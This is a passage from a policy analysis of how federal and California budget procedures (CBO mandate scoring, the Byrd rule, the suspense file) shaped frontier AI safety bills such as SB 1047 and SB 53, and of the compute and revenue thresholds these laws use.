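Several members of the House want to extend the objection to mandates on companies. The House passed bills to broaden UMRA in four successive Congresses between 2011 and 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, but none became law. Besides extending the objection, a 2021 version would have counted "reasonably foreseeable" indirect costs and ended the exemption for rules from most independent agencies. Representative Virginia Foxx introduced the current bill, H.R. 580, the *Unfunded Mandates Accountability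 and Transparency Act of 2025* (2026), with two Democrats among her co-sponsors. A House committee sent it to the full chamber in January 2026.

The change would matter most to the few bills that impose large costs on a handful of companies, which could include a strict frontier AI law. Under the existing rule for mandates on governments, a bill avoids the objection if it provides enough money to cover them. Congress is unlikely to pay AI companies to test their own models, so supporters of a costly AI law would probably have to win an extra vote before debate could begin. A majority that wanted the law could still win that vote, but opponents would get a recorded vote on the cost alone, based on an estimate that leaves out the law's benefits.

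### The cost of a compulsory wait

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law for frontier AI developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One part would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. CBO's method gives a rough idea of how an estimate might treat that wait.

The budget score would be small. Hiring 50 people to check that companies were waiting would cost the government $12 million a year, at the $240,000 per person that CBO used for the Chip Security Act. Congress would have to appropriate the money, so the deficit row in the estimate would show zero.

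The cost to companies is harder to estimate. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*, that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $11.1 billion per 60 days. If a 60-day wait cost Anthropic 2 per cent of its sales, it would lose about $220 million in revenue, slightly more than the $214 million threshold. At the same rate, a 90-day wait would cost it about $330 million.

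CBO counts lost income rather than lost revenue, though, and a company that sells less also spends less. Suppose Anthropic spends 40 cents on computing and other running costs for every dollar of sales (an invented figure). Losing $222 million in sales would then save it $89 million, and CBO would count $133 million, well under the threshold. Fortune also reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. The wait could still cost the company money by increasing its losses, so CBO would have to compare its income with and without the wait.

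Other companies would have to wait too, and CBO would add their losses together. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter. With the same 2 per cent loss and the same running costs, the two companies would together lose about $211 million over 60 days, $3 million below the threshold. A third company or a second wait in the same year would push the total above it.

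The 2 per cent is also a guess, and it may measure the wrong loss. Amodei's rule would restrict how a company uses a model inside its own laboratories. The company could keep selling that model during the wait, but it would lose sales later because its next model would be delayed. If the next model would have raised Anthropic's sales by 10 per cent, a 60-day delay would cost it $1.1 billion in revenue and about $665 million in income. CBO could count that loss, as it counted lost income for H.R. 8283. It could also decide that the law only restricts research and treat the lost sales as an indirect effect, like the advertising income in S. 836, in which case the mandate's cost might be close to zero.

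The estimated cost of the same rule could therefore be near zero or more than three times the threshold, depending on which costs CBO counts as direct. Under present rules, that judgement has little procedural effect. It would have a large effect if Congress passed a law like the 2021 version, and the clause on foreseeable indirect costs would push CBO towards the higher figure.

### The Byrd rule and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

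A budget test has already changed one major proposal to remove AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have barred states and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI, except criminal laws, for ten years. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, Weil (2025) notes that the clause almost certainly could not have won the 60 votes an ordinary bill needs to get past a Senate filibuster, and suggests that this may be why it went into a reconciliation bill.

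Under the Byrd rule, a provision must affect the budget, and that effect must not be "merely incidental" to the provision's other purposes. A provision with no budget effect of its own can stay if it is a necessary term or condition of one that has such an effect. If a senator objects to a provision, it takes 60 votes to overturn the presiding officer's ruling. In practice, the parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on its rules, hears both parties beforehand, and the majority usually drops whatever she advises against.

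The House had attached its moratorium to $500 million for updating the Commerce Department's computer systems. Weil argued that nobody could seriously call a ten-year ban on state AI laws a necessary condition of that spending. He pointed to the parliamentarian's advice against a higher federal minimum wage in 2021. CBO had found that the increase would substantially affect the budget through federal pay, benefit programmes and taxes, but the parliamentarian judged those effects incidental to a change in labour policy. She advised against legal status for some undocumented immigrants on similar grounds, although CBO had also estimated a large budget effect for that provision.

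Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for the states. It became a "temporary pause" linked to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays states to extend internet access. The parliamentarian cleared this version in June. Axios (2025) reported that she approved it because individual parts of the section now had a CBO score with a small effect on the budget. Sources told Axios that adding $25 million for service agreements on AI infrastructure had helped.

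A cost estimate too small to matter in an ordinary budget debate helped keep a temporary ban on state AI laws in the bill. The minimum wage proposal had a far larger estimate, but it was a standalone rule, whereas Cruz's text made the ban a condition of a grant. Senators could therefore argue that a state accepted the ban by taking the money.

The remaining dispute was over how much money the condition covered. The bill added $500 million to BEAD, which already had about $42 billion. Cruz's office had described the pause as a condition on the new money, but Democrats and outside lawyers read the text as letting the administration withdraw existing grants and return them only to states that suspended their AI laws. The parliamentarian reopened her review. On 27 June, Senate Democrats announced that she had found the pause complied with the Byrd rule as long as its conditions applied only to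 the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause*.

That ruling would have removed most of the pressure on states. Split equally among the fifty states, the full programme would give each about $850 million, while the new money would give each $10 million. A large state that valued its AI laws could turn down $10 million without much trouble.

*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) found that, despite the ruling, the version in circulation on the afternoon of 30 June would still most likely reach all $42.45 billion. The second problem it identified was that the clause said no state receiving the money "may enforce" its AI laws, and courts have let companies sue under similar wording in other statutes. An AI company could have asked a federal judge to block a state law, or used the moratorium as a defence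 when a state sued it. Arnold and Bullock argued that a state's promise to the Commerce Department can be a condition of a grant, but that a right for outside companies to sue cannot. They proposed making the loss of the new money the only penalty.

The Senate never had to settle either point. Axios had calculated that if every Democrat voted to strike the pause, four Republicans would have to join them, and Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley had already said they opposed it. On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the reconciliation bill, which then became law.

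The parliamentarian had approved a version of the moratorium, so the Byrd rule did not defeat it. The rule did make Cruz turn a flat ban into an offer that states could refuse, and then shrink the offer. It applies equally to provisions that add regulation and provisions that remove it. A senator who tried to put mandatory testing of AI models into a reconciliation bill would face the same obstacle, and could most easily get around it as Cruz did, by making the testing a condition of federal funding.

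Supporters of overriding state AI laws have since turned to ordinary legislation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers one attempt, a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. An ordinary bill is not subject to the Byrd rule but can still be filibustered. Members could also raise the cost objection, since overriding state law is a mandate on governments, but it is unlikely to be much of an obstacle. For example, S. 836 would override conflicting state privacy laws unless they protect young people more strongly, and CBO estimated that this would cost the states nothing.

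## How do state fiscal reviews change AI safety bills?

A California appropriations committee can stop a bill by itself, whereas in Congress a cost estimate mostly informs members and has procedural force only in a few narrow cases. State Senator Scott Wiener's two bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, both survived appropriations review but lost provisions during it or soon afterwards. The fiscal estimates and the dates of the amendments suggest the cost to the state explains few of those losses.

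### The suspense file

In each house of the California legislature, a bill goes to the appropriations committee after the policy committees approve it. The committee's staff estimate what the bill would cost the state, and a bill that meets the threshold ($50,000 in the Senate, $150,000 in the Assembly) goes on the suspense file. The committee's leaders decide in private what happens to these bills. In May and August, the chair reads out the result for every bill on the file, often several hundred in one sitting. The committee can pass a bill, pass it with amendments, or "hold" it, which usually ends the bill but sometimes postpones it to the following year.

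Legislators created the file to weigh expensive proposals against each other. They also use it to drop controversial bills quietly and to please powerful interests, as CalMatters reported in May 2026.

The procedure leaves little record of anyone's reasons. At the Assembly hearing of August 2024, members agreed to a single motion covering all the bills they were passing, and the chair announced that the others were held, so nobody had to vote against a bill to stop it. After the May 2025 hearing, Assemblymember Isaac Bryan complained that the Assembly committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, had never explained her concerns about his bill on ticket resales, which ticketing platforms strongly opposed. Wicks told reporters that her staff had been in touch with his office.

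In May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee stopped 29 per cent of the 432 bills on its suspense file, and the Assembly committee stopped 35 per cent of 666, according to CalMatters. A year later the Senate committee stopped 90 of 332 and the Assembly committee 169 of 637, about 27 per cent in each case. On 13 August 2026 the Senate committee stopped about 150 of 560, also about 27 per cent, according to the results in its *Suspense File Hearing* (2026).

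The thresholds are so low that almost any bill that gives a state agency real work meets them. The California Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $2 million a year for eight staff and some outside consultants, or about $250,000 per post. At that rate, a bill that requires one new employee goes on the file in either house. Being on the file is therefore weak evidence that a bill is expensive for a state whose governor proposed a $322 billion budget in 2025. But it gives the committee's leaders a chance to stop or rewrite the bill.

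The staff estimates cover state funds. Unlike CBO's mandate estimates, they do not include what companies would spend to comply.

### SB 1047 and the Frontier Model Division

SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, check whether a model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and keep the ability to shut it down. The June 2024 version would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's Government Operations Agency, supervised by a five-member board, to review developers' yearly certifications, accredit auditors and advise the Attorney General on violations.

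According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the division would have charged developers fees to cover its reasonable costs. The state would still have faced other costs, such as court cases. Gillmore (2024), in *California Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Heats up AI Debate*, reported that the appropriations staff estimated the total at up to $10 million a year, about 67 times the Assembly threshold. The staff expected a higher total if the regulators needed extra staff or the bill led to a lot of litigation. The appropriations committee put the bill on the suspense file on 7 August, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy.

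Eight days later Wicks announced decisions on a file of 315 bills. She opened by saying the state's "pretty constrained" budget weighed heavily on the committee. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024), a transcript of the hearing, records that SB 1047 passed "with author's amendments", meaning Wiener had accepted them. Wicks described the amendments in one sentence, as changes to reporting and auditing and a narrower plan for CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers. She did not mention the Frontier Model Division.

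Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 removed the proposed Frontier Model Division. Developers would instead send their safety plans to the Attorney General, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener argued that the bill would lose little without a separate regulator because the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcement. Some of the division's tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency, and the final bill kept a Board of Frontier Models.

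The same package of amendments made several changes that had little to do with the state's budget:

- It replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, where the earlier text had required "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.
- The Attorney General could seek civil penalties only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.
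- Developers who spent less than $10 million on adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

These changes might have saved some money on court cases, but they mainly answered the industry's objections. In July, Anthropic had written to Wicks, the chair of the fiscal committee, proposing that the bill punish companies for causing catastrophes and rely less on enforcement before any harm. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. After the hearing, Wicks said that legislators wanted guardrails that did not stifle innovation and economic growth, a policy aim that concerned the industry more than the state's budget. Opponents also argued mainly about the industry. The following week, for example, CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a study by Encina Advisors.

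The budget may have had more to do with the loss of the division. A new office needs money before its first fees arrive, so a legislature short of funds has reason to avoid creating one. In May 2025, when the state faced a $12 billion deficit, Wicks said it was not a year for "developing new offices, new agencies, new departments". But this explanation is weaker for SB 1047, because the division would have collected fees and the board survived. The industry also had reasons to prefer a bill without a specialist regulator.

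The Assembly amended the bill again on 22 August and passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it. In the part of his veto message that legislative staff later quoted, he objected that the bill applied strict standards to the largest models even when people used them for basic tasks.

### SB 53 in 2025

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations on frontier AI in June 2025. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations. The Senate had passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before the report came out, so the Assembly appropriations committee was the first fiscal committee to examine the provisions that followed the report.

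Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations published their cost estimate for SB 53 on 20 August 2025. At that point the bill would have required large developers to publish a safety protocol, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and, from 2030, hire an independent auditor every year, with penalties of up to $10 million. According to the committee's *SB 53* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and would need new funding to do the work. The Government Operations Agency estimated that designing CalCompute would cost $2.5 million, but could not break that figure down. The CalCompute provisions would take effect only if the state later decided to fund them, so passing the bill did not commit the state to spending the money.

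The committee passed SB 53 by 11 votes to 1 at the end of August. Most of the changes people remember came afterwards, in amendments dated 5 September. They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue above which a company counts as a large developer. They also excluded contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm.

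The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that Wiener's bill was narrower "to address opposition concerns". The state's costs do not explain the two best-known cuts, which removed the audits and lowered the maximum penalty. Developers would have paid for the audits, and the August estimate has no separate line for them, although the Attorney General would have received a summary of each one. The estimate also counted no income from penalties, so lowering the maximum did not change it. CBO, by contrast, counts expected fines as savings and might have scored the same cut as a loss.

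The 5 September version was not clearly cheaper for the state. It now required incident reports to go to the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that Assembly members received before the final vote, gives the Appropriations staff's revised figures.

| State body | Estimate of 20 August | Estimate after the 5 September amendments |
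|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | Unknown; at least the low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff to enforce the law |
| Office of Emergency Services | None | Possibly low millions a year, plus one-time costs to set up incident reporting |
| Department of Technology | None | Possibly hundreds of thousands a year |
| Government Operations Agency, for CalCompute | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |
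| University of California, Labor Commissioner and courts | Unknown | Unknown |

The amendments took away the work that the Department of Justice had said it could not absorb and gave most of it to another agency. The annual cost stayed in the low millions and may have risen slightly.

Not all senators saw the new figures. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still gave the August estimate, which included $2 million a year for the Department of Justice, partly to review incident reports that would now go to the Office of Emergency Services. Senators probably did not rely closely on the estimate, since nobody corrected it.

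The legislature's analyses link the September changes to the bill's opponents, and business groups' response fits that account. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the August version, but by September it had joined two technology associations in an "oppose unless amended" position. In their letter, the three groups thanked Wiener for improving the bill but still objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. Appropriations leaders may also have asked privately for some of the changes, since much of their bargaining happens out of public view.

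After the September amendments, SB 53 went back to the privacy committee, which approved it 12 to 1. The list of votes shows no second appropriations hearing. The Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7 on 12 September, and it took effect in January 2026.

### Other AI bills on the file

The August 2025 files included more than 30 bills on technology and AI, according to LAist's *California lawmakers kill plans to curb AI-manipulated prices*. Legislators stopped bills on software that sets rents and prices, and one that would have made data centres disclose their energy use. They passed bills on companion chatbots and employers' use of AI, but removed a worker's right to appeal from one of the workplace bills.

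They also put off two safety bills until 2026. One would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure such as dams and wastewater systems. The other, AB 1405, would set up a state register of AI auditors and minimum standards for their work, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Within roughly a week, California postponed this system for registering AI auditors and dropped a major source of work for them by removing the audits from SB 53.

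A year later, on 13 August 2026, the Senate committee passed AB 1405, the auditor register bill, without amendment, while the Assembly committee held SB 833, the critical-infrastructure bill. Legislators had postponed the auditor register in a year of deficits, and the committee passed it when the budget looked better, which is consistent with cost having been the obstacle. The better budget did not help SB 833 in the same way.

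The Assembly file that day had 293 bills. Judging by their titles in the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026), at least a dozen dealt directly with AI systems or AI-generated likenesses. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2026), the transcript of the hearing, shows that the committee passed eight of these and held four:

- It passed three bills on companion chatbots and others on AI in psychotherapy, automated decision systems, digital replicas, synthetic performers and AI standards.
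- It held SB 833, a bill on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), a proposal for a working group on AI use, and a bill on health-related digital replicas.

The committee held four of the dozen AI bills, which is close to the usual rate, so there is no sign in the file that it treats AI bills more harshly than others. It said at the start of the hearing that it often holds bills because they duplicate existing law or because the money would do more good elsewhere, but it gave no reason for holding any of these four.

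### The ballot measure and Colorado

A ballot initiative avoids the suspense file because voters decide on it directly, but it still gets a fiscal estimate. In January 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the California legislature on the budget, assessed a proposed initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission. The commission would review frontier companies' safety plans every year and decide whether to certify them. In limited circumstances, it could delay a company's plans to expand what its AI systems can do.

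The office estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, several times as much as SB 53. It expected companies to cover most of this through registration fees, penalties and yearly charges of up to 0.5 per cent of their California revenue. At the maximum rate, the yearly charges alone would cover a $30 million annual cost if the companies paying them had combined California revenue of $6 billion. The state could also lend the commission up to $10 million, with interest, to get started.

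The office also considered whether companies might change their research or investment in California and so reduce the state's tax income, a question the appropriations staff had left out of their estimates for SB 53. It called the effect uncertain and gave no figure. An estimate of the lost tax income could matter more than the commission's running costs, because a small fall in the taxes that AI companies and their employees pay could exceed $30 million.

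In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI and discrimination that was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 Governor Jared Polis called a special session to deal with a budget shortfall and put the AI law on the agenda as well. Legislators moved its start date to 30 June 2026. A delay postpones what agencies must spend to run a law, but it also gives companies more time to press for changes, so the timing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more.

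### Does the cost decide, or give cover?

If cost to the state decided whether bills advanced, committees would stop more of them when money was short, and there is some sign that they do. The Assembly committee stopped 35 per cent of its file in May 2025, when the state had a large deficit, and 27 per cent in May 2026, when the budget outlook had improved. On a file of 637 bills, that is a difference of about 50. The Senate committee's rate fell only from 29 to 27 per cent. Two years are too few to rule out other causes, such as a different mix of bills, and both committees still stopped about a quarter of their files in 2026.

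Cost can also shape a bill before any committee sees it, and the rates don't capture that effect. Wicks told reporters in 2025 that she had urged members to be "very mindful of cost" as they prepared their bills. In May 2026 the committees largely halted new spending programmes that had no way to pay for themselves. A legislator who expects that treatment will write in fees, give new duties to an existing agency, or make spending depend on a later budget decision. SB 53 creates no new regulator and makes funding for CalCompute conditional. But Wiener was also responding to a veto and an expert report, so nobody can tell from the text how much of the bill's modest design came from the budget.

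If cost were mainly a pretext for policy changes, the committees would make changes that save the state nothing, and they clearly do. Some amendments on the 2026 file were about money, such as removing a section from an electricity bill to reduce the utility regulator's workload. Others were purely about policy. For example, the Assembly committee amended a wildlife bill to let dogs pursue wolves in certain circumstances, which has little to do with the state's finances.

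The frontier AI bills fit this second pattern better:

| Change | When it came | Likely saving to the state |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: no Frontier Model Division | Fiscal committee, August 2024 | Some, but developers' fees would have paid for the division |
| SB 1047: weaker legal standard and less enforcement before harm | Fiscal committee, August 2024 | Small, from fewer court cases |
| SB 53: no independent audits | After the fiscal committee, September 2025 | None estimated |
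| SB 53: maximum penalty of $1 million | After the fiscal committee, September 2025 | None estimated |
| SB 53: incident reports to a different agency | After the fiscal committee, September 2025 | None; the cost moved with the work |

Only the removal of the Frontier Model Division has a plausible budget explanation, and even that one is weak. The fiscal committee still mattered to SB 1047, because its leaders could use the suspense file to stop the bill two weeks before the session ended. This gave Wiener a strong reason to settle with his critics before 15 August. The estimate of up to $10 million a year put the bill on the suspense file, but any estimate above $150,000 would have done the same, so the exact figure probably made little difference.

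Cost is a real concern for legislators, not only a pretext. They have to balance a budget, and a committee judging several hundred bills in one day can't fund them all. When an agency says it cannot absorb the work, as the Department of Justice did over SB 53, they have good reason to hesitate. Cost and politics can also work together, since a chair may be willing to find $2 million for a popular bill but not for one that powerful companies oppose.

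Hold rates cannot show which of these explanations is right, because expensive bills also tend to be more ambitious and attract more opposition. A better test would compare Assembly bills that staff expect to cost just under $150,000 with bills just over that amount, since only the more expensive bills go on the file. If bills just over the threshold failed much more often, the file itself would be the likely cause. But authors may trim their bills to stay under the threshold, which would bias the comparison. The test would also reveal little about frontier AI bills, which are likely to cost the state millions of dollars and so to go on the file however their authors draft them.

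## Why do AI safety laws apply only above a certain size?

A coverage threshold is a level of revenue, training cost or computing power above which a law applies to a developer or model. Every frontier AI law that a US state has passed contains one, and so did SB 1047. Legislators use these thresholds to limit a law's total cost and so that most businesses have no reason to oppose it.

Size thresholds are common outside AI. The Dodd-Frank Act puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer Federal Reserve scrutiny, and regulators don't have to show that a particular bank is dangerous. MetLife was not a bank, so regulators had to make a specific case for supervising it, and they lost in court.

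A law that covers few companies also has a low total cost. Suppose a safety framework costs a company $2 million a year to write and maintain (an invented figure). Brookings estimates that California's SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Eight companies would together spend $16 million a year. A federal law that put the same duty on 108 companies would cost them $216 million a year, just above CBO's threshold for private-sector mandates.

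### The thresholds in use

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill also set a threshold for when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for it. In the June 2024 version, the threshold was 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data. The August amendments added the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

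SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 training operations but replaced training cost with revenue. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer" and has a few basic duties. A frontier developer whose revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. The revenue threshold was $100 million until the amendments of 5 September 2025, so a company with $300 million in revenue dropped out of the large category a week before the final votes.

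New York's original RAISE Act, as JD Supra describes it, counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. The act also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment she signed in March 2026 adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, and the amended act has no separate rule for distilled models.

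| Law | What it measures | Who has the heaviest duties | Who may update it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing; for fine-tuning, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million | Developers of covered models, whatever their revenue | A state agency for computing power, from 2027; only the legislature for the $100 million |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers above the revenue line | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
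| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53; academic research at New York universities is exempt | The legislature, with yearly advice from a new office from 2028 |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027, some duties from 2028) | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, with yearly independent audits | The legislature, with yearly advice from the state emergency agency from 2029 |
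| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations by default | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | The European Commission, which can also use other measures |

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American one, so it covers more models, and it is also less rigid. The regulator can look at a model's benchmark results, its energy use or whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can flag a dangerous model that doesn't meet the numerical criteria. The Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models has no fixed threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

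### The case for a threshold

Much of the cost of obeying a safety law is fixed, because a small company needs roughly the same documents as a big one. A compliance cost of $2 million a year would be 40 per cent of a $5 million training budget but 0.2 per cent of a $1 billion one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in its proposal for regulating frontier systems that they cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. When it supported SB 53, Anthropic wrote that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not carry unnecessary burdens.

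Computing power is also a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and know early which rules will apply. Tests of a model's dangerous abilities can't give an answer until the model exists, and nobody can count its users until after release. The California Department of Technology, which is collecting views on SB 53's definitions, likewise looks for early, simple decisions that outsiders can verify.

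Governments also lack a better measure of risk for now. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that cost and computing power can be poor proxies for risk, but argue that they may be the only workable ones until agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

It is harder to show that size thresholds help bills pass. SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, and the Assembly's privacy committee stressed that the bill would not burden start-ups, yet much of the industry opposed it and Newsom vetoed it. SB 315 has a similar computing threshold and passed the Illinois House unanimously, with OpenAI's endorsement. But SB 315 and SB 53 also require less than SB 1047 did, mostly disclosure. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other frontier companies already do. A high threshold probably helped these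 bills, but their lighter duties may have mattered more.

### The case against

A company's revenue has no direct connection with what its models can do. A new laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors but had no products would have no revenue. It could train the most capable model in the world and still owe only the basic duties under SB 53, unless a large company controlled it. The original New York text would have covered the laboratory because of its spending on computing.

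Before SB 53 adopted a threshold based on company size, Newsom's own experts had advised against thresholds based on general properties of a company, such as its number of employees. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that small companies can build influential and risky models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, and that a company-size threshold can also catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no duties unless it trains a model above 10^26 operations. It does not solve the problem of small companies building risky models.

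Three business groups, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted that passage against SB 53. According to the Assembly's floor analysis, they wanted the bill to "focus on model risk, not developer size". They had an interest in this, since large technology companies gain if smaller rivals have to follow the same rules. Taken literally, their proposal would have widened the law and raised its total cost, giving start-ups a reason to oppose it. In its findings, the legislature partly concedes the objection. According to a related bill in the Illinois General Assembly, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation.

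Models behind the frontier also catch up quickly. A commenter quoted in a 2024 report by the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, estimated that open models took six months to a year to match OpenAI's. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were still some months behind the leading models. At that pace, a dangerous ability that first appears in a large company's model could appear within about a year in an open-weight model, whatever its developer's revenue.

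Even a short lag helps the case for thresholds, because the leading companies usually reach a dangerous ability first and tests of their models can warn everyone else. The warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before the others catch up, and the US laws are slow to adjust. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If legislators passed a bill on that advice in September 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, which could have been faster, but the September 2025 amendments removed that power.

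Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, which would include foreign developers. But a state can fine a company with American customers and offices much more easily than one that posts its model weights online from abroad.

### How the lines age

Cheaper computing raises the number of operations needed to reach a dollar threshold and lowers the cost of reaching an operations threshold. SB 1047's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, were equivalent at a price of $1 per billion billion operations. At 25 cents, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $25 million, and the bill would no longer cover it. A developer would have to use four times as much computing to be covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence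 Models Act* (2024) noted that the legislature might then have to lower the $100 million threshold if models trained with 10^26 operations turned out to be dangerous.

A threshold based only on training operations covers more models as computing gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring reported in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be ordinary by then, and the agencies will have to read reports on them all. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers are shifting computing from training a model to running it, so the training total is a weaker indicator of what the model can do.

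Fine-tuning is a particular weakness of size thresholds. The Assembly committee compared a leaked estimate of GPT-4's training data, about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of words), with OpenAI's statement that 50 to 100 examples can begin to change a model's behaviour. Those examples come to about 200,000 tokens, or one part in 65 million of the training data. A company can therefore alter a model with a tiny fraction of either the 3 × 10^25 operations or the $10 million that SB 1047 proposed as thresholds. Under both versions of the bill, the original developer would have stayed responsible for the altered model, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee its safety across such a wide range of changes.

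Outsiders also struggle to check which companies are above the threshold. Brookings wrote that no existing model met the 10^26 threshold, which it placed several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs, but the Assembly committee had already put the leading models at about a tenth of it in June 2024. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail if companies alone decide whether it applies to them, and cite widespread non-compliance with an earlier AI rule in New York. Cloud providers could help to verify computing totals, but not for companies that train on their own chips.

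### Which duties suit a threshold

The harm from a badly placed size threshold depends on what the law requires above it. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. If the threshold for registering models is too low, a few companies fill in unnecessary forms, a burden the researchers call negligible beside the risks. If the law bans certain releases, a badly placed threshold could keep a harmless product off the market or let a dangerous one through, so the researchers would want careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can revise.

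The state laws mostly follow this logic. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), every developer above 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about a new model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only companies above the revenue line must also publish and follow a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and share the cost of the office that runs the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the yearly audit for the same group. Revenue is a reasonable test for these duties because it measures whether a company can afford them.

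Incident reporting rules could also cover small developers. Bommasani and colleagues note that a company pays to report only when something has gone wrong, so the rules would cost most small developers almost nothing in a normal year. Illinois encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the computing threshold.

These thresholds are least suited to rules that stop or delay a model. Under SB 1047, a developer could not have released a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, but an equally dangerous model trained with slightly less computing would have faced no such ban. Bommasani and colleagues suggest using computing power, if at all, as a first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. A law could use it to decide who must test their models, then use the test results to decide which models to restrict. The expensive restrictions would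 then apply to the dangerous models, but regulators would need tests they trust. SB 53 and its successors also use computing power as a filter, but their second filter is revenue rather than test results.

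## How are the costs to AI companies estimated, and how reliable are the figures?

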